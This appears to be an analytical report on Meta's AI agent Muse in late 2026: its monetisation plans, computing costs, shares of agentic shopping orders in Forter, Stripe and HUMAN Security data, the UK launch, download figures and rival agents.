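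Plaid described the connection differently on the day of the launch. It said it supplies Muse's finance features with balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details, so that Muse can help with a budget or an unwanted subscription (McGuirk, 2026, *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*). Plaid's remark is therefore better evidence that people let Muse see their finances than that they bought things with it.

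This is somewhat surprising, given how few people in the surveys would share card details with an AI. It is evidence against the idea that users connected their calendars to Muse but not their bank accounts. However, a few users could produce heavy activity. An agent that checks one person's balance every hour makes 168 requests a week, while a budgeting app that checks once a day makes seven. Plaid also had a commercial interest in Muse's success, and Zuckerberg didn't say how many bank accounts were connected.

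After shopping, the most popular uses were personal productivity and tasks that connected Muse to email, calendars and other services. Zuckerberg gave no percentages for these either. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg took their popularity as a sign that users trusted Muse's security. Some probably did, but Muse can't arrange a meeting without seeing a calendar, so people who wanted the help had little choice but to give it access. Nearly all of them had also done so before 20 October, when the leak of shared Muse pages became public.

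### How Meta plans to earn money from Muse

Under the plan Zuckerberg described, most people would continue to use Muse for free, and businesses would pay Meta a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. People would subscribe for more advanced models or more computing, and businesses for extra features, according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*. Meta had offered the two paid plans since the launch, and its *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) had introduced a version of Muse for small businesses on 29 September.

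The Chinese translation includes another possible source of income, which is that users would be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalise their content and advertising. At launch, Meta had promised to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems. An optional connection might not break that promise, depending on what data it shared, but it would let Meta earn advertising revenue from people who agreed to it.

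Meta usually builds a large audience for a new product before trying to make money from it. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked whether Meta could do the same with Muse, which cost so much more to run. Zuckerberg replied that Meta would start making money from Muse "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", because of computing costs and how much shopping was already taking place.

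Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its existing apps, and Zuckerberg expected Muse to reach an even higher level over time. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, took this to mean that Muse would bring in more per user than the existing apps. The Chinese translation adds a note that the revenue figure covers what Muse users bring in across all of Meta's apps. If the note also applies to the forecast, Zuckerberg may only have meant that someone who used both Muse and Instagram would bring in more than someone who used Instagram alone, which is a much easier target.

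The stricter version would be hard to reach through fees, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Meta earns $300 a year from an American user of its existing apps and charges businesses 5% on sales through Muse (it has not announced a rate). An order of $200 would bring in $10, so the average user would have to place 30 orders a year. If only a quarter of users shopped, each shopper would have to place 120 orders a year, worth $24,000. A fee of 10% would halve these numbers, but many retailers have thin margins and would resist it. Unless shopping with Muse became much more common, Meta would need subscriptions or advertising as well.

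Meta also needed a way to collect the fee from shops that had no agreement with it and might not recognise Muse's orders. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expected that agents would eventually stop using websites the way people do. Meta was developing a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol with Shopify, Walmart and other companies, so that a customer's agent could deal directly with a business's agent. These sales would leave a record of Muse's role, so Meta could charge the fee.

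Li acknowledged that adoption by businesses "will likely be uneven", since many would worry about losing their direct relationship with customers. Osmonbekov pointed out that Meta would gain influence over which sellers people found. Sunny K S noted that businesses also have to work out whether Muse brings them new sales or only takes a share of sales they would have made anyway. A shop that pays 5% on orders from its regular customers is worse off. Amazon had already blocked Muse, and it seems to have little reason to pay for an agent that could send its customers elsewhere.

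### The cost of running Muse

Meta needed this income because Muse uses so much computing. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse would be very demanding in the near term, but that Meta expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient over the next year. Muse could then become profitable once its revenue had grown. 东方财富网's summary also cites cost as a reason Meta had not yet released Muse worldwide. If so, the 10 million accounts reflect both how many people wanted Muse and how many Meta was willing to serve.

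Meta planned to have enough computing for more than a billion people within a few years, about 100 times as many as had set up Muse by October. 董's report estimates hardware costs of $300 to $500 per user, which implies $3 billion to $5 billion for 10 million people and $300 billion to $500 billion for a billion. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, hardware for a billion people would cost $30 billion to $50 billion, still ten times the original cost for 10 million. That would be expensive but possible, at about a fifth to a third of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

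Part of the improvement is supposed to come from smaller models. Zuckerberg said Meta first trains a very capable model, then transfers its abilities to smaller ones that cost less to run. Meta planned to release a more efficient model soon that would match Muse Wonder. But a lower cost per task may not reduce the cost per user. If Muse becomes more capable, people may give it longer jobs, which the free tier lets them do without paying more.

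In the meantime, Zuckerberg intended to pay for Muse's expansion with cash from Meta's main business. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter. Even so, the company spent $2.1 billion more than it took in, with almost $35 billion going to capital expenditure. Meta had also recorded a $9.9 billion charge for its settlement with the states, but 字母榜 reported that it would pay in instalments, so the settlement can't account for all of the shortfall. It is unclear how much of the spending was for Muse, since the same data centres also serve Meta's advertising and other AI products.

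Muse had contributed very little revenue so far. Meta's apps brought in $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising in the quarter, mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. Muse was on sale for 23 days of that quarter, and its subscriptions were at most part of that sum. The summary of the call suggests that AI products might begin to add revenue in 2027 and bring in large-scale income later.

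### Figures Meta did not give

In his translated remarks, Zuckerberg did not say how many monthly users, subscribers or orders Muse had, what its total sales were, or how often it completed what people asked it to do.

A count of monthly users would not have been very informative yet. Sensor Tower had put downloads at 2.5 million around 21 September, so about three-quarters of the 10 million accounts were probably less than a month old on the day of the call. Anyone who had set up Muse in that month had used it at least once, so the count would have been high even if most of them never came back.

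The lack of a success rate is more serious. Meta's daily share counts someone who gives up on ordering a pizza after three tries the same as someone whose order arrives. A success rate would be hard to define for open-ended goals such as lowering a bill, but Meta could have published the share of purchases that failed after the user approved them.

Zuckerberg's statements are compatible with either large or small total sales. If a quarter of all 10 million people had each placed one $200 order, they would have spent $500 million. If the quarter referred only to the 2.5 million daily users, and one in ten of those shoppers had completed a single $200 order, the total would have been $12.5 million.

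## Shopping orders, the UK launch and 20 million downloads, November to early December

Zuckerberg told investors in October that shopping was Muse's most common use, but didn't say how many orders it had placed. In late November, two companies that handle online purchases published figures. Forter, which screens orders for fraud, found that Muse placed about half of the orders AI agents made with its merchants. Stripe, whose wallet Muse uses to pay, found that all AI agents together still accounted for a tiny part of its business. Meta opened Muse in the UK the same month, and total downloads were above 20 million, according to figures from JPMorgan.

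### Muse's share of orders by AI agents

In *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday*, Faisal (2026) cites a CNBC report that Muse placed 51% of agentic orders on Forter's network in the week to 22 November, compared with 24% for Grok and 22% for ChatGPT. Faisal reports that Muse's share was 53% from 22 to 28 November. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) gives the same share for 23 to 29 November.

| Period | Muse | Grok | ChatGPT | Instinct | ChatGPT Agent | Google | Source |
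|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week to 22 November | 51% | 24% | 22% | Not given | Not given | Not given | CNBC, in Faisal |
| 18 to 24 November | 51% | 22% | 18% | 4% | 3% | 2% | Forter, in Faisal |
| 23 to 29 November | 53% | 19% | 18% | 6% | 2% | 2% | Forter |
| 1 September to 29 November | 47% | 15% | 25% | 8% | 3% | 2% | Forter |

The first two rows cover slightly different days. CNBC may also have combined ChatGPT with ChatGPT Agent, a separate OpenAI product that operates a browser, since the two products' shares in the second row add up to 21%.

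Muse extended its lead mostly by taking share from ChatGPT, which had 25% of agentic orders over the whole 90 days but only 18% by late November. ChatGPT's number of orders probably still rose, because Forter's network had 16 times as many agentic orders at the end of the period as in the first week. Muse did not exist in that first week, so if it placed 53% of the orders at the end, it accounted for more than half of the increase. The other agents' orders grew about 7.5-fold, partly because of the season.

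### How Forter recognises an agent's order

ChatGPT and Google's agent buy through commerce protocols, which are agreed formats for a shop to hand its checkout to an agent. Forter can easily attribute these orders because the agent identifies itself. Muse, Grok and Instinct use the shop's ordinary pages instead, so Forter has to work out that the customer was software. Fraud screeners usually rely on signs such as the browser type and network address. Muse's browser runs in Meta's data centres rather than on a home computer, which may help screeners detect it.

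Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, about two weeks after the launch, so its data doesn't include Muse's earliest orders. These include orders from the first week, when Meta had to ask Stripe for higher limits. The 90-day share covers 20 days on which Forter could not have counted any Muse orders, but this lowers the share only a little because agents placed few orders of any kind in early September.

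Agentic orders were 229% higher in the week Forter started detecting Muse than a month earlier. Some of that increase may be due to the new detection, since Forter would previously have counted Muse's purchases as made by people.

Forter could also mistake other software for Muse. Faisal reported on 25 November that Forter had found 92% of Muse's orders in North America. Meta had by then released Muse only in the United States and Canada. The other 8% may come from travellers or from purchases at foreign shops, but some may be orders that Forter wrongly attributed to Muse.

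The share of agentic orders that went through shops' own pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Forter seems to assign each agent a single ordering method, since the shares of Muse, Grok, Instinct and ChatGPT Agent add up to exactly 80%. Kaziukėnas had found structured checkout modes in Muse's code at launch, so some of that 80% may not have involved filling in a form.

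### What agents spent per order

Muse's average order was $219 over the 90 days to 24 November and $229 over the 90 days to 29 November. A $10 rise in five days is large for a 90-day average. Either people made some unusually expensive purchases around Black Friday, or Forter revised its data.

Forter lists $229 as Muse's 90-day average, but Faisal gave it as the average for all agents in Black Friday week. Forter's average for all agents was $237 over the 90 days and $218 for the peak shopping season, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

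Agents' orders were thus more than twice as large on average, but a minority of expensive orders accounts for much of the difference. Of agentic orders, 26% were under $50, another 46% were between $50 and $200, and 4% were over $1,000. The median order was therefore between $50 and $200. Travel orders averaged $509 and food deliveries $119. Forter's averages are consistent with the figure of more than $200 that Zuckerberg gave in October.

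Larger orders don't show that agents persuade people to spend more, either. People may use agents only for purchases that take a lot of comparing, such as flights, and buy everyday items such as toothpaste themselves.

### A 197-fold rise from almost nothing

Forter found that agentic orders were many times higher than in the 2025 peak season, and the multiple rose during November. It was 75 for 1 to 25 November, 115 in Faisal's Black Friday report, and 197 in Forter's 30 November update, which covered 26 to 30 November. The reports of a 115-fold rise used an earlier figure from a live page.

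It is unclear whether Forter compared the same days in both years. If it compared Cyber Week with an average week of the 2025 season, the multiple would be larger than if it had used Cyber Week in both years. Forter may also have recognised fewer agents a year ago than it does now.

The more important problem is that the 197-fold rise started from a tiny base. A company that went from two agentic orders in 2025 to 394 in 2026 would have the same increase. Muse's 53% is similarly limited because it is a share of agents' orders and doesn't measure what share of all orders agents placed.

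### Agents' share of all shopping

Agents placed about one in every 6,150 orders (0.016%) on Black Friday, according to the 7 December article *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). If Muse placed 53% of the agents' orders, as it did on Forter's network that week, it placed about one in 11,600 of all orders.

If the same ratio held on Forter's network, a 197-fold rise would mean agents had placed about one order in a million the year before.

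Stripe's figures are consistent with a share this small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 1 December that agents placed $20 million in orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period in 2025. If that total was unchanged in 2026, agents would account for about one dollar in 2,000, or less if it grew.

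Comparing this with Manic's figure requires converting the share of spending into a share of orders. If Stripe's payments grew by 19%, as the total volume that Forter approved did, and agents' orders were 2.2 times as large as other orders, as they were on Forter's network, then agents placed about one order in 5,300. This check is rough because Stripe also handles payments unrelated to shopping, such as companies' software subscriptions. Manic's ratio may also rest partly on the same data. But the estimate would have to be about 50 times too low for agents to have placed anywhere near 1% of orders.

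International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reported that agents made less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday. This is true but misleadingly suggests that their share was close to 1%.

The $20 million also limits how much people can have bought with Muse that weekend. At $218 each, that is about 92,000 orders. Even if Muse had placed all of them, that would be fewer than one order for every 100 people who had set up Muse by October. Some Muse purchases may not have gone through Stripe, but the number is probably not huge because Muse's usual wallet is Stripe's Link. So most of the shopping that Meta described in October was probably browsing and comparing rather than buying.

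Meta's income from these orders would also have been small. Even if the whole $20 million had come through Muse, which is far more than its likely share, a 5% fee would have earned Meta $1 million over the busiest shopping weekend of the year.

People interpreted Stripe's total differently. Brian Stempeck, co-founder of Evertune, a startup that tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, answered that the technology was three months old and that people who used it seemed to be coming back. Stripe sells the wallet that many agents use, so it has an interest in interpreting the total optimistically, but it also has the transaction records.

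Tedeschi published some of those records on 28 November, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*. Spending through agents on Black Friday was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, purchases were up 71% and the number of shoppers was up 49%. A third of the shoppers were using an agent for the first time.

By a rough calculation from these figures, almost all of the increase in agent shoppers on Black Friday came from first-time users. For every 100 people who shopped through an agent the previous Friday, 149 did so on Black Friday, of whom about 50 were new and 99 had used an agent before. Each shopper also made about 15% more purchases, and each purchase was about 14% larger. Ordinary shopping also rises on Black Friday, so these figures don't establish that agents took business from other ways of buying.

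Far more people used AI to help them shop than let it pay. According to the National Retail Federation, 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend (Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. CBS News had written two months earlier that AI commerce was starting to take off, but so far this was true of asking AI for advice and hardly of letting it buy.

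### Why HUMAN Security's figure for Muse is higher

*Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites from bots, attributed roughly 70% of agentic retail activity during Cyber Week to Muse. Prior took this as a sign that Meta's commerce plans were making real progress, but HUMAN counts requests to websites, and an agent sends many of them for every purchase. If Muse opens 40 pages to compare strollers and its user buys nothing, HUMAN records 40 requests even though Forter has no order to record.

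Forter's and HUMAN's figures may largely agree. ChatGPT's protocol orders need few visits to a shop's pages, so they hardly appear in traffic data. On Forter's network in the week of 23 November, Muse placed 66% of the orders that agents made through shops' own pages, which is close to HUMAN's 70%. The two companies have different customers, though, so this could be a coincidence.

In October, Muse sent 59% of agent requests, up from about 40% in September, according to HUMAN data that Rijo (2026) reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. Muse sent 3.7 times as many requests as ChatGPT Agent, and three OpenAI products together sent about 30% of the total. Muse's share was higher in Cyber Week, at 70%, perhaps partly because that figure covers only retail sites.

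Of all agent requests in October, 85% went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. The share of shopping trips that ended in a purchase could be higher, because an agent can make many requests on one trip. If an agent opened 50 pages on each trip and only the last was a checkout, 2% of requests would reach a checkout, even though every trip did.

Total agent traffic grew 2.6-fold from September to October, while checkout requests roughly doubled, so the share of traffic that reached a checkout must have fallen from about 2.5% in September. The October share was still about twice as high as a year earlier, when HUMAN Security found that less than 1% of agent traffic involved payment or checkout.

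Security firms' estimates of Muse's traffic differ because the firms counted differently. HUMAN Security put Muse at 72% of daily agent requests in late September, averaged over an unstated number of days. DataDome, a competitor, put it at 33% of requests from AI browsers for all of September, although it detected Muse only in the last nine days of the month. HUMAN warned in its analysis of the 2025 season that its data cover only interactions it has verified and do not measure agents' market shares.

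Traffic grew about as sharply as orders did. HUMAN reported 150 times as much agent traffic for Cyber Week (The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News*, 2026), and Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, had recorded a 100-fold increase by mid-October (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). But agents made up less than 1% of the traffic to retailers' websites, according to an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that Faisal cited.

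### Which shops let agents in

Amazon had blocked Muse in September for breaking its terms of use, but by late November it was in talks with Meta about restoring access. eBay also refused to allow other companies' agents. Muse therefore could not be used for many of the most routine online purchases, and an agreement with Amazon could raise its orders considerably even if its number of users stayed the same.

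Walmart took the opposite course and in October opened Agent Gateway, a service that connects outside AI assistants directly to its online store. Muse fills the cart after a user connects a Walmart account and tells it what to look for (AiSeek, *Meta brings Muse to the UK*, 2026). It cannot see the user's past Walmart purchases. This arrangement lets Walmart make the sale and keep valuable customer data from Meta. It also makes Muse less useful for reordering, since the user has to name the brand.

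Shopify had given Muse access to its merchants' checkouts in September. Many other shops had no policy on Muse, so whether it could buy from them depended on their security software. Talk Commerce's *Will That New Agent Check Out or Be Blocked?* (2026) raised this issue with merchants two days before Black Friday. Blocking all automated browsers also turns away customers who shop through Muse. Forter advised shops to judge the identity and intent behind each order instead. Forter sells that service, but the problem is real.

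Visa and the internet company Cloudflare offer another solution, in which an agent signs its requests so that a shop can verify where they come from. If Muse and its rivals adopted it widely, shops could admit the agents they trust, and counts of orders placed by agents would involve less guesswork.

Agents' small share of shopping is an imperfect measure of demand, partly because of these blocks. Some people may have asked Muse to buy something from a shop that blocked it, and neither Forter nor Stripe would count that attempt as an order.

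### The UK launch

Meta launched Muse in the UK in late November, around Black Friday. The UK was the first country outside North America to get Muse, and British users could reach it in the same ways as Americans.

Meta announced eight retail partners for the UK launch: the fashion retailers ASOS, Marks and Spencer, JD Sports and the Debenhams Group; the beauty retailers LookFantastic and Cult Beauty; the supermarket chain Sainsbury's; and the electronics retailer Currys. In the United States, Muse had started by browsing shops that mostly had no agreement with Meta, and Amazon blocked it within two weeks. With partners in place, Meta could avoid some of that conflict in the UK.

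The scope of the partnerships is less clear. AiSeek, which summarised reports by the Guardian and others, notes that Muse may not have access to every product at each partner. AiSeek also associates Stripe's wallet and Shop Pay with retailers that use Shopify, so Muse may need another way to pay at some of the eight partners.

Shruti Dube, Meta's director for the UK, said millions of Britons would now be able to use an agent that they control. Her figure refers to potential users of Muse. Two British regulators, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, have warned that AI agents could expose people to fraud and the misuse of personal information, though they also see room for innovation.

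### Where the 20 million figure came from

On Sunday 29 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, shared JPMorgan figures that put Muse's downloads since its launch at more than 20 million. The first 10 million had taken nearly 40 days and the next 10 million about 28. The bank's note cited Sensor Tower data, at least for the busiest day, so the total is most likely another outside estimate rather than Meta's own count. It agrees with Sensor Tower's October figures, probably because it comes from the same firm.

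Ten million downloads in 28 days is about 357,000 a day, 43% more than the 250,000 a day of the first 40 days. This would be unusual, because most new apps slow down after their first weeks.

The dates are hard to reconcile, however. The first 40 days ended around 18 October, and the next 28 ended around 15 November, two weeks before Wang's post. If Muse passed 20 million downloads then and kept the same pace, it had about 25 million by the time Wang wrote. If it passed 20 million just before the post, the second 10 million took about six weeks, at roughly 240,000 a day, slightly slower than the first 10 million. JPMorgan specified 28 days, which favours the earlier date. Either way, people were still installing Muse about as fast as in its first 40 days, or faster.

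This also means the totals 96.7 KISS FM gave on 26 November were probably out of date. Muse could not have gone from 14 million downloads to 20 million in three days, because its record for a single day was 600,000. The station's figure of 11.2 million accounts may have been just as old, so it is poor evidence of a slowdown.

Muse set that record on Sunday 22 November, five days before Black Friday and four days after Reuters published its investigation of Muse's privacy problems. Large numbers of people evidently still tried Muse, although downloads could have been even higher without the investigation. The cause of the record is unclear. Sensor Tower's published estimates of Muse's advertising end around 20 October, so they don't show whether Meta increased it before the holidays.

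The UK can account for only a small part of the total. Muse had been available there for only a few days, and the UK has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so at the early American rate it would have added about 50,000 downloads a day.

Sensor Tower ranked Muse the top free app in the United States on the day of Wang's post, ahead of ChatGPT and Claude. A few days earlier, it had been first on Google's chart and second on Apple's, according to AiSeek's summary of the Guardian, so it had not held first place on Apple's chart continuously since September. Muse ranked much higher on Android than at launch, when it was No. 338 in a single category of Google Play.

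The new figures did not include accounts, daily users or retention. If Sensor Tower's October estimates still applied in late November, 23% of new users would have returned after two weeks. But people who install an app in its third month are often less enthusiastic than its first users, so the share could have fallen.

### Dots and other rivals

OpenAI announced Dots, its personal agents, on 29 September as a rival to Muse. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Fortune reported. The data from Forter and Stripe end by 30 November, and JPMorgan published its download figures on 29 November, so none of these figures can show whether Dots drew anyone away from Muse.

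There was little sign of competition from Dots before then. Muse's downloads reached their record almost two months after OpenAI's announcement. Forter does not list Dots among the agents that place orders, perhaps because few people had access or because Forter counts purchases made through Dots under ChatGPT.

Grok was a stronger rival in shopping orders. It had 15% of agentic orders over the 90 days but 19% in the last week of November, so its share rose at the same time as Muse's. Instinct, a startup's agent, had 8% over the 90 days and 6% in that week.

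The price of Dots may limit its effect on Muse at first. Most Muse users pay nothing and would have to start paying $20 a month to switch. Those who already pay that much for ChatGPT can try Dots at no extra cost, so they are the users Meta is most likely to lose.
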